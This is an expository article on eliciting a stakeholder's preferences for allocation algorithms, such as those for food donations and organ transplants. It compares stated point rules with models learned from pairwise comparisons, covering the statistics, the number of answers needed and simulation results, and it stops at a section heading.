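# Pairwise comparisons and explicit rules as ways to model a stakeholder's decisions

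## Two ways to turn a person's views into a decision model

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values and putting it into a form that a decision procedure can use. Economists, market researchers and health planners have practised it for decades. More recently, it has been used to design algorithms that divide something scarce among people, such as donated food, kidneys or the better shifts at a restaurant. The designer of such an algorithm has to decide how much each consideration should count, and one way to do so is to ask the stakeholders, the people with a stake in the result, how they would want the decisions to be made.

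A stakeholder can state a decision rule directly, usually as points for each consideration, which gives an *explicit rule*. Alternatively, the stakeholder can answer a set of *pairwise comparisons*, questions that show two cases and ask which one to favour. A statistical procedure then looks for the rule that best fits the answers, which gives a *learned model*. Both the explicit rule and the learned model give each case a score, so a researcher can check whether the two agree for the same person, and they may not.

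### Why model a single person

The simplest reason to model stakeholders is the number of decisions. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built models of individual stakeholders for a food charity whose dispatchers each had to assign more than a hundred donations on a busy day. The charity cannot consult its donors, volunteer drivers and food pantries about every donation, but a model of each can rank the possible recipients within seconds, and the charity can count the rankings as votes. *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in shift work. The manager of a small workplace may know who needs which hours, but workers in a large one may have no contact with the person who writes the schedule.

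People also differ too much for one shared model to describe them. Of the 18 participants in the shift-work study who worked as cashiers, six ranked cashier work as their favourite task, five ranked it as their least favourite, and seven put it in between. For kidney allocation, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a separate model to each survey participant because moral judgements vary substantially between people. The models are pooled afterwards, by a vote or by averaging their weights.

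Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, asked 26 people roughly 40 questions each, averaged the weights they inferred, and trained a heart allocation policy to maximise a score based on those averages. In a simulation on US records from April to December 2019, the policy reached 95% of the score achievable with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. The comparison slightly favours the new policy, because the existing one wasn't designed to maximise these weights. The 26 respondents also all came from academic communities. If a health system adopted a policy of this kind, any error in the weights would directly affect who gets a heart.

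Each of their questions compared two versions of the whole transplant system. For instance, one version gained 9.7 life years per donor and reached 62.6% of waiting patients from disadvantaged areas, while the other gained 10.4 life years and reached 57.2%. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that a choice between two patients confuses the means of allocation with its ends. Most of the literature, however, asks about individual cases, as does the example below.

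### The list of features

Both methods start with a list of features, which are recorded properties of a case that may matter to the decision. The kidney surveys described each patient by number of dependants, life years the patient would gain, years spent waiting, and number of crimes committed. The shift-work study used, among others, total weekly hours and whether shifts fell on the same days each week. The food charity's list had eight features, including the travel time between donor and recipient and the poverty rate in the neighbourhood the recipient serves.

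Researchers usually draw up these lists from interviews and deliberately leave some things out. In the food study, Lee and colleagues kept the considerations that stakeholders mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They dropped the recipient organisation's type and address, because these could hint at its clients' race, gender or age and so bias the answers. In the heart study, clinical experts helped choose the six outcomes.

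So the model already reflects a good deal of judgement before the stakeholder answers anything. Neither method can give weight to a consideration that is missing from the list. Someone writing an explicit rule may notice the gap and complain about it, but in a learned model the effect of the missing consideration mostly looks like random error in the person's answers.

### A rule made of points

Suppose a person scores recipients on two features, travel time and poverty rate, measured on the scales the food study used. The points for travel time fall evenly from 30 at 0 minutes to 0 at 60 minutes. The points for poverty rise from 0 at a poverty rate of 0% to 30 at 60%.

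Recipient A is 10 minutes away and serves a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 20%. It earns 25 points for travel and 10 for poverty, 35 in all. Recipient B is 30 minutes away and serves a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 50%. It earns 15 points for travel and 25 for poverty, 40 in all, so the donation goes to B.

In general terms, the designer rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, with 1 at the end that the person favours, and the score of a case *x* is

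score(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … = *w*·*x*

where each *w* is a weight. Recipient A becomes the pair (0.83, 0.33), recipient B becomes (0.5, 0.83), and the person's weights are (30, 30).

This form makes assumptions that the person may not share. It treats the step from 0% to 10% poverty as worth exactly as much as the step from 50% to 60%, and it lets a short drive make up for low need at a constant rate. The UK government's 2024 guidance on scoring policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, accepts straight-line scoring in its light-touch version and leaves diminishing returns to the full method. It also warns analysts to listen for the phrase "it depends on" when they ask about a criterion, since that suggests the criteria interact. Explicit rules don't have to be additive. People in the food study often wrote rules that moved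 in steps, and a stated rule can include exceptions, such as a limit on driving time that no amount of need can override.

### Why a weight needs a range

Thirty points for poverty measures how much the person cares about poverty only in relation to the scale's range. Over the range from 0% to 60%, it comes to half a point per percentage point. Suppose the designer had drawn the scale from 0% to 100% and the person, with the same views, had again said 30. Each percentage point would then add only 0.3 points. A would score 25 + 6 = 31, B would score 15 + 15 = 30, and the donation would go to A. To keep the original rule, the person would have had to notice the longer scale and say 50.

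A weight is therefore how much a feature adds to a case's score over a given range of that feature, and it has no meaning without the range. The UK guidance gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate the options. The guidance recommends *swing weighting*, in which the group picks the criterion whose gap between best and worst option matters most, gives that gap 100 points, and then judges every other gap against it.

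Without help, people adjust poorly for the range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking and found that directly stated importance weights did not respond to the range. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions (where the person adjusts one feature until two differences matter equally) did respond, but less than they should have. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the cases, a choice of jobs. When the range of vacation days doubled, from 10–20 to 5–25, people gave it no more importance relative to a fixed $10,000 range of salary. Baron quotes the decision analyst Ralph Keeney calling this "the most common critical mistake".

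That is a problem for explicit rules as people often state them, though a careful interviewer can reduce it by asking about swings. Pairwise comparisons partly avoid it, because the person compares 10 minutes with 30 minutes and never has to put a number on the whole scale. But context still influences the answers. In a well-known problem that Baron recalls, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but very few would do so to save $5 on a $125 jacket. The time and the saving are the same in both cases, yet the implied trade-off between them changes with the price of the purchase.

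### Working back from choices

The learned model can use the same weighted sum. What it adds is an account of error. In a *random utility model*, the person gives each option a score, *w*·*x* plus some random error, and picks whichever option comes out higher. A then wins unless the errors happen to favour B by more than A's lead, so that

P(A over B) = F(*w*·(*a* − *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of feature values and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores tie.

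The shape of F depends on how the errors are distributed. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes the two common cases. If the difference between the two errors follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which originated in the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. In this model, F(*t*) = Φ(*t*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the spread of the error. If the difference follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, with F(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*/*s*)), where *s* sets the scale of the noise. The food study fitted the normal version and the shift-work study fitted the logistic one.

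To fit the model, the computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. For example, with travel fixed at 30 points, A and B score the same when poverty is worth 20 points, so choosing A is some evidence that poverty is worth less than 20 to that person. Many such answers, on pairs that tie at different poverty values, gradually narrow the estimate.

If the person who stated 30 points for poverty answers a series of these questions, and the answers imply only 15, the order of the two recipients reverses.

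| | Travel time | Poverty rate | Explicit rule (30 and 30) | Learned model (30 and 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient A | 10 min | 20% | 25 + 10 = 35 | 25 + 5 = 30 |
| Recipient B | 30 min | 50% | 15 + 25 = 40 | 15 + 12.5 = 27.5 |

A now leads by 2.5 points. With logistic noise of scale 10, the model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.25)), or about 56%. (Normal noise with the same spread gives 55%, so the choice of curve matters little here.) Under this model, the person would pick B 44% of the time even if their views never changed, and if a researcher asked the question twice, the two answers would match only about 51% of the time. A lead of 25 points would put A at 92%. Inconsistent answers on close pairs are therefore expected, but frequent reversals on lopsided pairs would suggest that something is wrong with the weights or the model.

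The heart study has some evidence on close pairs. After the main questions, each participant answered ten more, and the learned weights matched 75.8% of these answers. Agreement rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues also accepted answers that went against the model by no more than 0.1 on its utility scale. The rise is partly because a looser test is easier to pass, but it shows that relatively few of the misses were large.

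The size of learned weights matters only relative to the noise. Weights of 30 and 15 with noise of scale 10 predict the same answers as weights of 3 and 1.5 with noise of scale 1. The answers can show only the ratio between the weights and how consistent the person is. Comparing a learned model with stated points therefore requires putting them on a common scale first, as the example does by holding travel at 30.

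Some doubts concern the formula itself. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, notes that random utility models assume that people are maximising something, while consumers sometimes do not make rational choices. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that models of this type fit a person if and only if two conditions hold. For that person, the right answer in one case must never depend on what happens in other cases, and the person must never find two options equal or impossible to weigh against each other. Many surveys build the second condition into their questions by using a *forced choice*, a comparison with no way to answer "equal", "undecided" or "neither", so any hesitation the person felt enters the model as noise.

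### Prediction and endorsement

The person in the example now has two rules that send the same donation to different places, and the arithmetic can't determine which one to use. The choice depends partly on how consistent the person's answers are, since unsteady answers could produce a 15 where steadier ones would have given 25. It also depends on how many comparisons the person answered, because a handful leaves a wide range of possible weights. Views may also change during elicitation. Somebody who says 30 at the start and chooses as if it were 15 an hour later may have thought harder about the driving in between, in which case the 15 reflects a new opinion and isn't evidence that the old one was mistaken. Finally, it matters whether people endorse the model built from their answers, and researchers can easily mistake accurate predictions for endorsement.

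*Held-out accuracy* is the share of a person's answers that a model predicts correctly, counting only answers that were not used to fit it. It is easy to measure. The kidney study, for example, fits each person's model to 70% of their answers and tests it on the other 30%. *Endorsement* is the person's judgement, after seeing a model and its decisions, that the model represents their view. Measuring it takes a further conversation with the person.

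A model can predict a person's choices accurately with weights that the person would reject. If travel time and poverty rate vary evenly and independently over their ranges, the 30-and-30 rule and the 30-and-15 rule agree on about nine in ten random pairs. If someone always chose by the first rule, the second would therefore predict about 90% of their choices, although it counts poverty half as much. For a similar reason, *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) measures error in predicted preferences separately from error in the estimated utility function.

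A model that accurately predicts a person's answers can also reproduce judgments they regret, such as ones they made because they were tired or kept picturing one particular food pantry. One participant in the food study chose his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices.

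People also sometimes endorse a model that predicts their answers poorly. In the shift-work study, the learned models of schedule preferences predicted held-out answers with an average accuracy of only about 56%, where guessing would give 50%, yet 15 of the 25 workers chose the learned weights over the importance levels they had stated themselves. Lee and colleagues report that workers paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figure. The weights may have captured something that 28 or so noisy answers per person could not confirm. Alternatively, people may readily accept a plausible set of weights when a tool presents it as their own. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by asking only for endorsement.

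## What theory says about pairwise answers and how many are needed

Whether 28 noisy answers can confirm a set of weights depends on the number of features, the amount of noise and how the researcher picks the questions. If a person's views follow a weighted sum, statisticians can estimate how many answers are needed. For some views that don't follow a weighted sum, no number of comparisons is enough.

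### Each answer rules out some weights

Recipient A in the earlier example is closer than recipient B but serves a less poor neighbourhood. On the rescaled features, A leads by 0.33 on travel and trails by 0.5 on poverty. If a person who never makes mistakes picks A, then 0.33 times their travel weight must exceed 0.5 times their poverty weight, so poverty counts less than two-thirds as much as travel. If the two weights are scaled to add up to 1, poverty's weight must be below 0.4, so this one answer rules out every value from 0.4 to 1.

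Using shares loses no information about a person's choices, because weights of (30, 15), (60, 30) and (2, 1) all rank any list of recipients in the same order. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) scales every set of weights to a length of 1 for the same reason. If a person's weights are drawn as an arrow from the origin, with the travel weight on one axis and the poverty weight on the other, only the arrow's direction affects their choices.

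The next question should halve the range of weights that still fit the person's answers. Suppose the person really gives travel time a weight of 30 and poverty a weight of 15, so that poverty has one third of the total weight. A researcher with no earlier answers first offers a choice between a recipient who is 15 minutes closer and one whose neighbourhood has a poverty rate 15 percentage points higher. The person picks the closer one, so poverty's share is below 0.5. The next choice is between a recipient who is 10 minutes closer and one whose neighbourhood has a poverty rate 30 percentage points higher. The person picks the one in the poorer neighbourhood, so the share is above 0.25. Two more halvings put the share between 0.3125 and 0.375. If travel's weight is fixed at 30, poverty's weight is then between 13.6 and 18.

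With three features, the possible shares of weight form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one feature. Each answer divides the triangle along a straight line and shows which side the person's weights are on. With eight features, the possible shares form a seven-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each answer rules out part of it.

The direction of the cuts matters as well as their number. Several nearly parallel cuts leave a long, thin region, in which one ratio between weights is known closely and another is left almost free. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, avoid this by choosing the cuts before the questions. They find the smallest ball that contains the remaining region, plan a set of cuts through its centre at right angles to one another, and then construct the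 pairs of cases that would produce those cuts. They prove that the region's width shrinks by at least a constant factor with each round, a guarantee that earlier methods of this kind lacked.

The proof assumes the person never makes a mistake. One wrong answer permanently eliminates the region containing their real weights. Wei and colleagues mention two existing remedies. Bayesian methods use each answer to make some weights less probable without eliminating them, and robust methods allow for a limited number of wrong answers.

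Some questions do nothing to narrow down the weights. If one recipient is both closer and poorer, anyone who values both things picks it, whatever their weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* uses such pairs in a proof. If every random question happens to have a winner on every feature, even unlimited error-free answers reveal nothing about the weights, because a model with any positive weights would predict those answers perfectly. Such pairs become rarer as independent features are added. With two, half of all random pairs have a winner on both, and with eight, fewer than 1% have a winner on all of them. They become more common again if the features rise and fall together.

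Noise in a person's answers can help a researcher infer their weights. A person who sometimes picks the worse recipient by mistake will do so more often when the two recipients are closer in score, so a researcher can estimate the gap from the frequency of mistakes and use it to work out the weights. But this only works if the model correctly describes how the error rate changes with the gap, so much of the information comes from an assumption about how people err.

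### From an angle to a share of decisions

An error in the weights matters only if it changes decisions. Each set of weights has a dividing line. If the difference between two cases falls on one side of it, the rule favours the first case, and if it falls on the other side, the rule favours the second. When two sets of weights point in directions that differ by an angle θ, their dividing lines cross at the same angle. The rules disagree exactly when the difference between the cases falls in one of the two opposite wedges of angle θ between the lines. These wedges take up 2θ of the full 360 degrees, so if pair differences spread evenly in all directions, the rules disagree on a share θ/180 of pairs (θ/π in radians). The formula is the same with more than two features, because only the plane that contains the two weight vectors matters.

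Baharav and colleagues credit the result to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), which examines how little a minority may agree with an average of everyone's weights. An angle of 26 degrees means disagreement on about 14% of pairs. The stated rule (30 and 30) and the learned rule (30 and 15) are 18.4 degrees apart, which means disagreement on about 10% of pairs.

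In all of those disagreements, the 30-and-30 rule sends the donation to the poorer, more distant recipient, and the 30-and-15 rule sends it to the closer one. The harm therefore falls entirely on distant recipients in poor neighbourhoods, even though 10% may sound tolerable.

The even spread is a strong assumption. Baharav and colleagues call it natural when the features are independent percentiles, but it is only approximately true then, because such cases fill a square or a cube and some directions are more common than others. The error is small. For the two rules above, an exact calculation with independent, evenly spread features gives 10.4%, while the formula gives 10.2%.

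Correlation can increase disagreement much more. Suppose that poor neighbourhoods tend to be far from the donors, with a correlation of −0.8 between closeness and poverty, and that the differences follow a normal distribution. The same two rules then disagree on 25% of pairs. If poor neighbourhoods tend to be close instead, with a correlation of +0.8, the rules disagree on only 3.5%. So a designer who wants to know how much an error in the weights matters should count disagreements on real cases, which is easy once both rules exist.

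*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) proves a looser version that covers many more situations. Log-concave distributions are a broad family that includes the normal distribution and uniform distributions over any convex shape. If the features are also uncorrelated and have equal spread, the share of disagreements is at least a fixed multiple of the angle. A model that predicts nearly all choices must therefore have nearly the right weights, which isn't true in general. The paper also shows that most disagreements between two similar rules fall on pairs that are close to a tie. These disagreements matter less if a near-tie means the stakes are low, but two patients with almost equal claims to a kidney both have a great deal at stake.

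### How many answers

For *d* features and an error of ε, a person who makes no mistakes has to answer on the order of *d*/ε randomly drawn questions. Balcan and Long prove that no method using random questions can beat this rate on log-concave distributions. In *active learning*, the researcher chooses each question based on the answers so far, as in the halving example, and the number falls to about *d*·log(1/ε). Fewer questions are needed because the researcher could already have predicted the answers to most random ones.

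When answers are noisy but the researcher knows the error curve and the pairs vary in every direction, the error in the weights shrinks roughly as √(*d*/*n*) after *n* answers, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, work out how the rate depends on the noise, assuming logistic errors and normally distributed differences between the paired options. Their parameter β measures how sharply choices follow the person's weights. About a third of the answers go against the person's own weights at β = 1, and about a tenth do at β = 5.

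The table gives the rates for eight features, the length of the food charity's list, and an error of 5%.

| Person and questions | Growth rate | Answers for *d* = 8, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, chosen questions | *d*·log₂(1/ε) | 35 |
| No mistakes, random questions | *d*/ε | 160 |
| A tenth of answers go the wrong way, random questions | *d*/(βε²), β = 5 | 640 |
| A third of answers go the wrong way, random questions | *d*/(β²ε²), β = 1 | 3,200 |

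These figures ignore constants, which could be large or small. Switching to natural logarithms alone changes the 35 to 24. The proven minimum for error-free random questions, which Hsu and Mazumdar give as (*d* − 1)/(8*e*ε), is 7 answers in this case. The table is therefore a guide to how the number of answers needed grows, but it isn't precise enough to set the length of a survey.

In the noisy rows, the 5% is the distance ε between two weight vectors of length 1, not the share of wrong decisions. A distance of 0.05 is an angle of about 3 degrees, which changes fewer than 2% of decisions. A designer who can accept the wrong decision on 5% of pairs can allow a distance of 0.157, which lowers the count in the last row from 3,200 to about 325.

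That is still about eight times as many questions as each person answered in the heart study. With 40 answers and eight features, the error is √(8/40), or 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees and changes about 14% of decisions. If only a tenth of the person's answers go the wrong way, the error falls to about 0.2 and the share of changed decisions to about 6%.

Choosing questions well should also help when people's answers are noisy, but the most useful question for the halving strategy is one where the two cases nearly tie, which is where the person is most likely to make a mistake. The procedure in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* therefore asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. For eight features, an error of 0.05 and fairly mild noise (logistic, with a scale of a tenth of the total weight), the person would pick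 the right case only about 55% of the time on the hardest questions. The total number of answers needed then runs into the hundreds, before including constant factors. The method also treats the repeated answers as independent, which they aren't if the person remembers their earlier answers.

### Curves, interactions and the alternative of stating a number

The same rates apply to curved scores if the designer counts the extra features. If the step from 0% to 10% poverty may be worth more than the step from 50% to 60%, the designer can split the poverty scale into segments and give each its own weight. Three segments for each of eight features make 24 weights, which raises the number of random questions needed from 160 to 480 if the answers are error-free.

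Wei and colleagues analyse curves for a single feature, estimated from questions about gambles. The total error comes from approximating a smooth curve with straight pieces and from the remaining uncertainty about each piece. Adding pieces reduces the first error but requires more questions to limit the second.

Modeling interactions between features takes more questions. Eight features form 28 pairs, so including an interaction for every pair brings the total to 36 weights, which would take 720 random questions or about 155 chosen ones. In practice a designer has to guess which interactions matter, and the learned model can't show any that the designer left out.

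By comparison, a person who writes an explicit rule gives eight numbers. The difference in effort is partly because a number can give more information than a choice. A choice between two cases can at best halve the set of possible weights, while a number from 0 to 30 picks one of 31 values, which gives as much information as about five perfect halvings.

But the stated weights may be wrong, and the same geometry shows how wrong they can be before comparisons do better. Suppose all eight features matter equally to the person, and each stated weight is typically off by half its true value, in a random direction. The stated weights then point about 25 degrees away from the true ones, which is about as accurate as 40 comparisons by the person who goes wrong a third of the time, if the constant is close to 1. For the person who goes wrong a tenth of the time, 40 comparisons are about as accurate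 as stated weights that are off by a fifth. By this rough estimate, a short survey of comparisons beats stated weights only if people state their weights quite badly or choose quite consistently.

Experiments are needed to tell which of these describes real people, but mathematically the two methods fail differently. Random slips in comparisons average out as the person answers more questions, whereas a person who ignores the range of a scale will make the same mistake however often they state the weight. Comparisons also have systematic errors. If the person relies on a feature that isn't on the list, or doesn't use a weighted sum, more answers make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

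### Wishes about the whole rule

All of these rates rest on the assumption that a person can judge each case separately. Flanigan and Si (July 2026) model people who also care about how a rule behaves overall.

In this model, a decision rule assigns an outcome to every possible case, and a *priority* ranks whole rules. Examples of priorities are "save as many people as possible" and "don't put an unfair share of the harm on one group". Each person has several priorities, each with a weight. When a survey asks about a single case, the person has to work out what each priority implies there. They consider the ways the rule might handle all the other cases and, for each of these, how much better one answer would be than the other by that priority. They combine these differences into one figure per priority, for example by averaging. Finally, they add up the weighted figures, with one total for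 the reasons to favour the first option and another for the second.

Standard random utility models keep only the difference between the two totals. Totals of 0.45 and 0.40 differ by 0.05, and so do totals of 0.05 and 0. In the first case the person has strong reasons on both sides, which Flanigan and Si call conflict. In the second the person is indifferent and hardly cares about either option. Under these models, a forced choice shows the same slight preference in both cases.

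The more surprising result concerns the *inseparable priority*, a wish about a rule's overall behaviour that nobody can judge one case at a time. Suppose there are only two equally common cases, and in each the rule must choose whether group A or group B bears some harm. A person wants the harm split equally, so a rule scores 1 if it splits the harm and 0 if one group takes it all.

| In case 2, the harm falls on | Put case 1's harm on A | Put case 1's harm on B | Right answer in case 1 |
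|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 (A takes it all) | 1 (even split) | B |
| Group B | 1 (even split) | 0 (B takes it all) | A |

A survey that asks only about case 1 doesn't determine the answer in case 2. In each case, half of the possible rules make A the better answer by one point and the other half make B better by one point, so the average difference is zero. The wish affects neither answer, although it may be what the person cares about most.

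The person may also have a weaker second priority, giving nine-tenths of their weight to an even split and one-tenth to sparing group A, because their family belongs to it. Only the family priority affects the answers. With logistic noise at a steepness of 10, the person spares group A about 62% of the time, compared with 99% for someone who cared only about family. Under a standard learned model, the 62% counts as a noisy preference for group A, and the best rule spares group A in every case. By the person's own priorities, that rule scores 0.10, an even split scores 0.95, and the worst rule available scores 0. Flanigan and Si's version of the example divides two goods between two people and has the same scores.

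Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this on every question, even unlimited answers to single-case comparisons fit any weight on it from zero up to (but not including) one. This holds even if the researcher knows that the person might have such a priority. The learned model would also predict held-out answers as well as any model could, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would see no sign of a problem.

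The outcome can be just as bad when the cancellation is only partial. If the person wants 52% of the harm to fall on group B and 48% on group A, the average leans slightly towards B in both cases. A standard model represents this as a preference for harming B, and the rule built from it puts all the harm on B, even though the person wanted a nearly even split.

### How much depends on the assumptions

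The proof depends on how people picture the rest of the rule when they answer, and Flanigan and Si's condition on this is fairly mild. The person must treat all possible versions of the rest of the rule alike, and if every version gives the same verdict, the combined verdict must match it. Averaging over the versions satisfies this, and so does going by the most favourable one.

People may well treat the versions differently. Someone who knows that harm has mostly fallen on group A may answer "B" each time to even things out. Their answers reflect that wish, but the learned rule misrepresents it by putting all the harm on B. So the method still fails without the assumption that people treat all versions alike, at least in this example.

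The model also treats each answer as depending only on the question. But a person who put the harm on A in one question might put it on B in the next for balance. A researcher could spot this alternation by looking at the order of the answers, although a standard fit would treat it as noise.

Exact cancellation is also a special case, because it needs the symmetry of the two-case example. For three or more recipients, Flanigan and Si prove only that the right answer to every question can reverse depending on what the rule does in other cases. The answers may therefore contain some evidence of the wish, which a standard model may then misread. Flanigan and Si cite fairness research as evidence that people care about distribution and equal treatment, which makes the problem plausible, but they don't measure how many people hold such wishes.

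A designer can avoid some of the trouble and still use comparisons. One way is to add the rule's history as a feature, such as the amount of harm each group has borne this year, so that a person can consider it when judging a single case. Another is to ask people to compare whole systems, since the impossibility result covers only questions about single cases. The heart study did this when it showed people the share of patients from disadvantaged areas that each version would reach.

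### What a stated rule leaves open

A person can state a wish for an even split in one sentence, but an ordinary points rule can't capture it, because points for travel time and poverty also score one case at a time. Explicit rules have the advantage only when they include a condition on the overall result, such as a quota or a cap on each group's share.

The sentence may also be ambiguous. Suppose group A has 1,000 members, group B has 100, and 110 people will come to harm. "Split the harm equally" could mean 55 people from each group, or the same rate in each, which is 100 from A and 10 from B. The person might want the balance to hold every month or only over several years. In a similar example from Flanigan and Si, "save as many people as possible" could mean that the rule should save the larger group as often as it can, or that it must always do so. They add that the person may not know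 which they meant.

Stating a priority in words also leaves out how much it should count against other priorities. Someone who says "split the harm equally", for example, hasn't said how much extra harm they would accept to get an even split. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights, which would at least be a sensible way to combine the two methods.

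## Simulations of elicitation with imperfect answers

The theoretical growth rates assume that a person's weights stay fixed and that a weighted sum is the right formula. Researchers can use simulations to find out what happens when these assumptions fail. They make up a set of weights and have a computer use them to answer pairwise comparisons, adding the imperfections they want to study. They then fit a model to the answers and measure how far it is from the original weights. They usually repeat this for dozens of simulated people, because any one set of weights might be unusually easy to learn.

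That last measurement is impossible with a real person, whose true weights are unknown. A researcher can only check whether the model predicts more of the person's answers, which contain the same kinds of error as the answers used for fitting. But a simulated person makes only the mistakes the researcher thought to include and has no opinion about the finished model, so simulations cannot show whether a stakeholder would endorse it. A method that fails on simulated people under mild conditions will probably struggle with real ones. One that succeeds could work for real people who resemble the simulated ones, but only other kinds of study can establish whether real people do.

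### Choosing the next question

Most of these simulations test active learning. In its Bayesian form, a program starts with many plausible weights. After each answer, it raises the probability of the weights that predicted that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. It then picks the question from a batch of candidates on which the plausible weights' predictions differ most, and repeats until the questions run out.

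Suppose two sets of weights are still equally plausible for someone who scores food recipients: 30 for travel and 15 for poverty, or 30 for each. With logistic noise of scale 10, the choice between recipients A and B from the earlier example does little to distinguish them, because A has a 56% chance of being chosen under the 30-and-15 weights and 38% under the 30-and-30 weights. A better comparison is between a recipient who is 45 minutes closer and one whose neighbourhood has a poverty rate 60 percentage points higher. The closer recipient then has a 68% chance of being chosen under the 30-and-15 weights and 32% under the 30-and-30 weights. This answer gives almost four times as much information as the first, but still only about a tenth of what an error-free answer that ruled out one set would give.

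Asking a stakeholder to choose between two identical recipients is useless, because every set of weights predicts a coin flip. The usual score therefore subtracts the average uncertainty of the separate predictions from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which gives zero for identical recipients. A simpler form of active learning keeps only the best-fitting weights and picks the pair they rate closest to a tie. It can waste questions on pairs that are close to a tie under every plausible set of weights.

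### People who change their minds

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared both forms of active learning with randomly drawn questions. They simulated 50 people for each setting, with between 3 and 15 features, and drew each weight at random between −1 and 1. The program therefore also had to learn whether a feature counted for or against a case. Each person answered between 5 and 50 comparisons, and the researchers then tested how well the fitted weights predicted that person's choices on 1,000 new pairs. Both forms of active learning beat random questions in every setting when the simulated people had stable preferences, made no errors and chose by a weighted sum.

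The researchers then had each person change their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some people kept only their most important feature, or only one picked at random. Others went from a single feature to all of them, or switched to entirely new weights.

With five features, when people's preferences changed after 10 answers, the Bayesian method regained its lead over random questions. This took at most about 10 more answers if people narrowed down to their top feature, and up to 20 if they switched to entirely new weights. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both forms of active learning did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Milder changes had less effect. For example, active learning kept its lead when people narrowed down to their top four features.

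Out-of-date answers hurt active learning in two ways. They stay in the data used to fit the model, as they would with random questions, and they also determine which questions come next. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. Their own fitting procedure treated all answers alike, so a better procedure might reduce the damage. But a designer would need to expect people's answers to change before making that adjustment, and discarding early answers is a substantial loss when each person answers only 30 or 40 questions.

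Later work suggests that gradual or continual change is more realistic than a single sudden switch. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions of choices between kidney patients. Many simplified, as some of the simulated people had, but gradually. Another 153, who were less consistent than the median participant in both their answers and their fitted weights, kept changing how much each feature counted. Some of this change is estimation error, since each session's model was fitted to only 60 answers. Even so, these people look more like someone whose weights vary all the time than like someone who changes once and then settles.

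### Noise and the wrong formula

The 2024 simulations also included people of that kind. With *preference noise*, a person's weights are redrawn around an average for every question. With *response noise*, the weights stay fixed and a random error is added to the difference in scores, as in a random utility model. Response noise mostly causes mistakes on close pairs, while preference noise can also cause them on lopsided ones.

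The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even at high levels of response noise, and at a level of 2 it began to do so after about 20 comparisons. The simpler method lost its advantage as response noise grew. At almost every level of preference noise, neither method did better than random questions, and above a level of 1 all three had trouble learning the weights.

The two noise levels aren't on the same scale, however. Each feature ran from 1 to 10, and with five features the typical score gap between two random cases is about 5 points. Preference noise at level 1, which redraws the weights, shifts that gap by about 4 points, while response noise at level 2 shifts it by 2. By a rough calculation, the preference noise reverses one answer in five and the response noise reverses one in eight. Part of the contrast between the two may reflect how much noise there was.

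The researchers also gave simulated people decision rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Some used a small decision tree, which might give extra priority to any patient over 50, whatever their exact age. Active learning helped little with these trees. With many features, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead of random questions after 30 comparisons, and with few features both forms of active learning did the same as random questions or worse. Other simulated people let features interact or relied on features missing from the list. Active learning kept its lead when there were only a few interactions or missing features, but lost it as their number grew. This makes sense because the program picks questions that distinguish between weighted sums, none of which matches the person's rule.

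Some later simulations are more encouraging about noise. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated 30 users of an assistive robot who compared the device's settings after trying them. Noise raised the number of questions needed, but it also increased the advantage of well-chosen questions over weaker ones. A flexible model, which could represent curves and interactions, kept improving after a linear model had stopped. The way the users' bodies responded to the device changed over time, but what they valued did not, so the result doesn't resolve the concern about people who change their minds.

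The choice of algorithm matters more when answers are noisy. Zilberstein and colleagues compared the algorithm behind their heart survey with one that uses close to the theoretical minimum number of questions. The two performed about equally well with perfect answers, but with noisy answers the survey algorithm's error was 30% smaller. An algorithm designed to use as few perfect answers as possible has little chance to correct a wrong one.

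### Forced answers from undecided people

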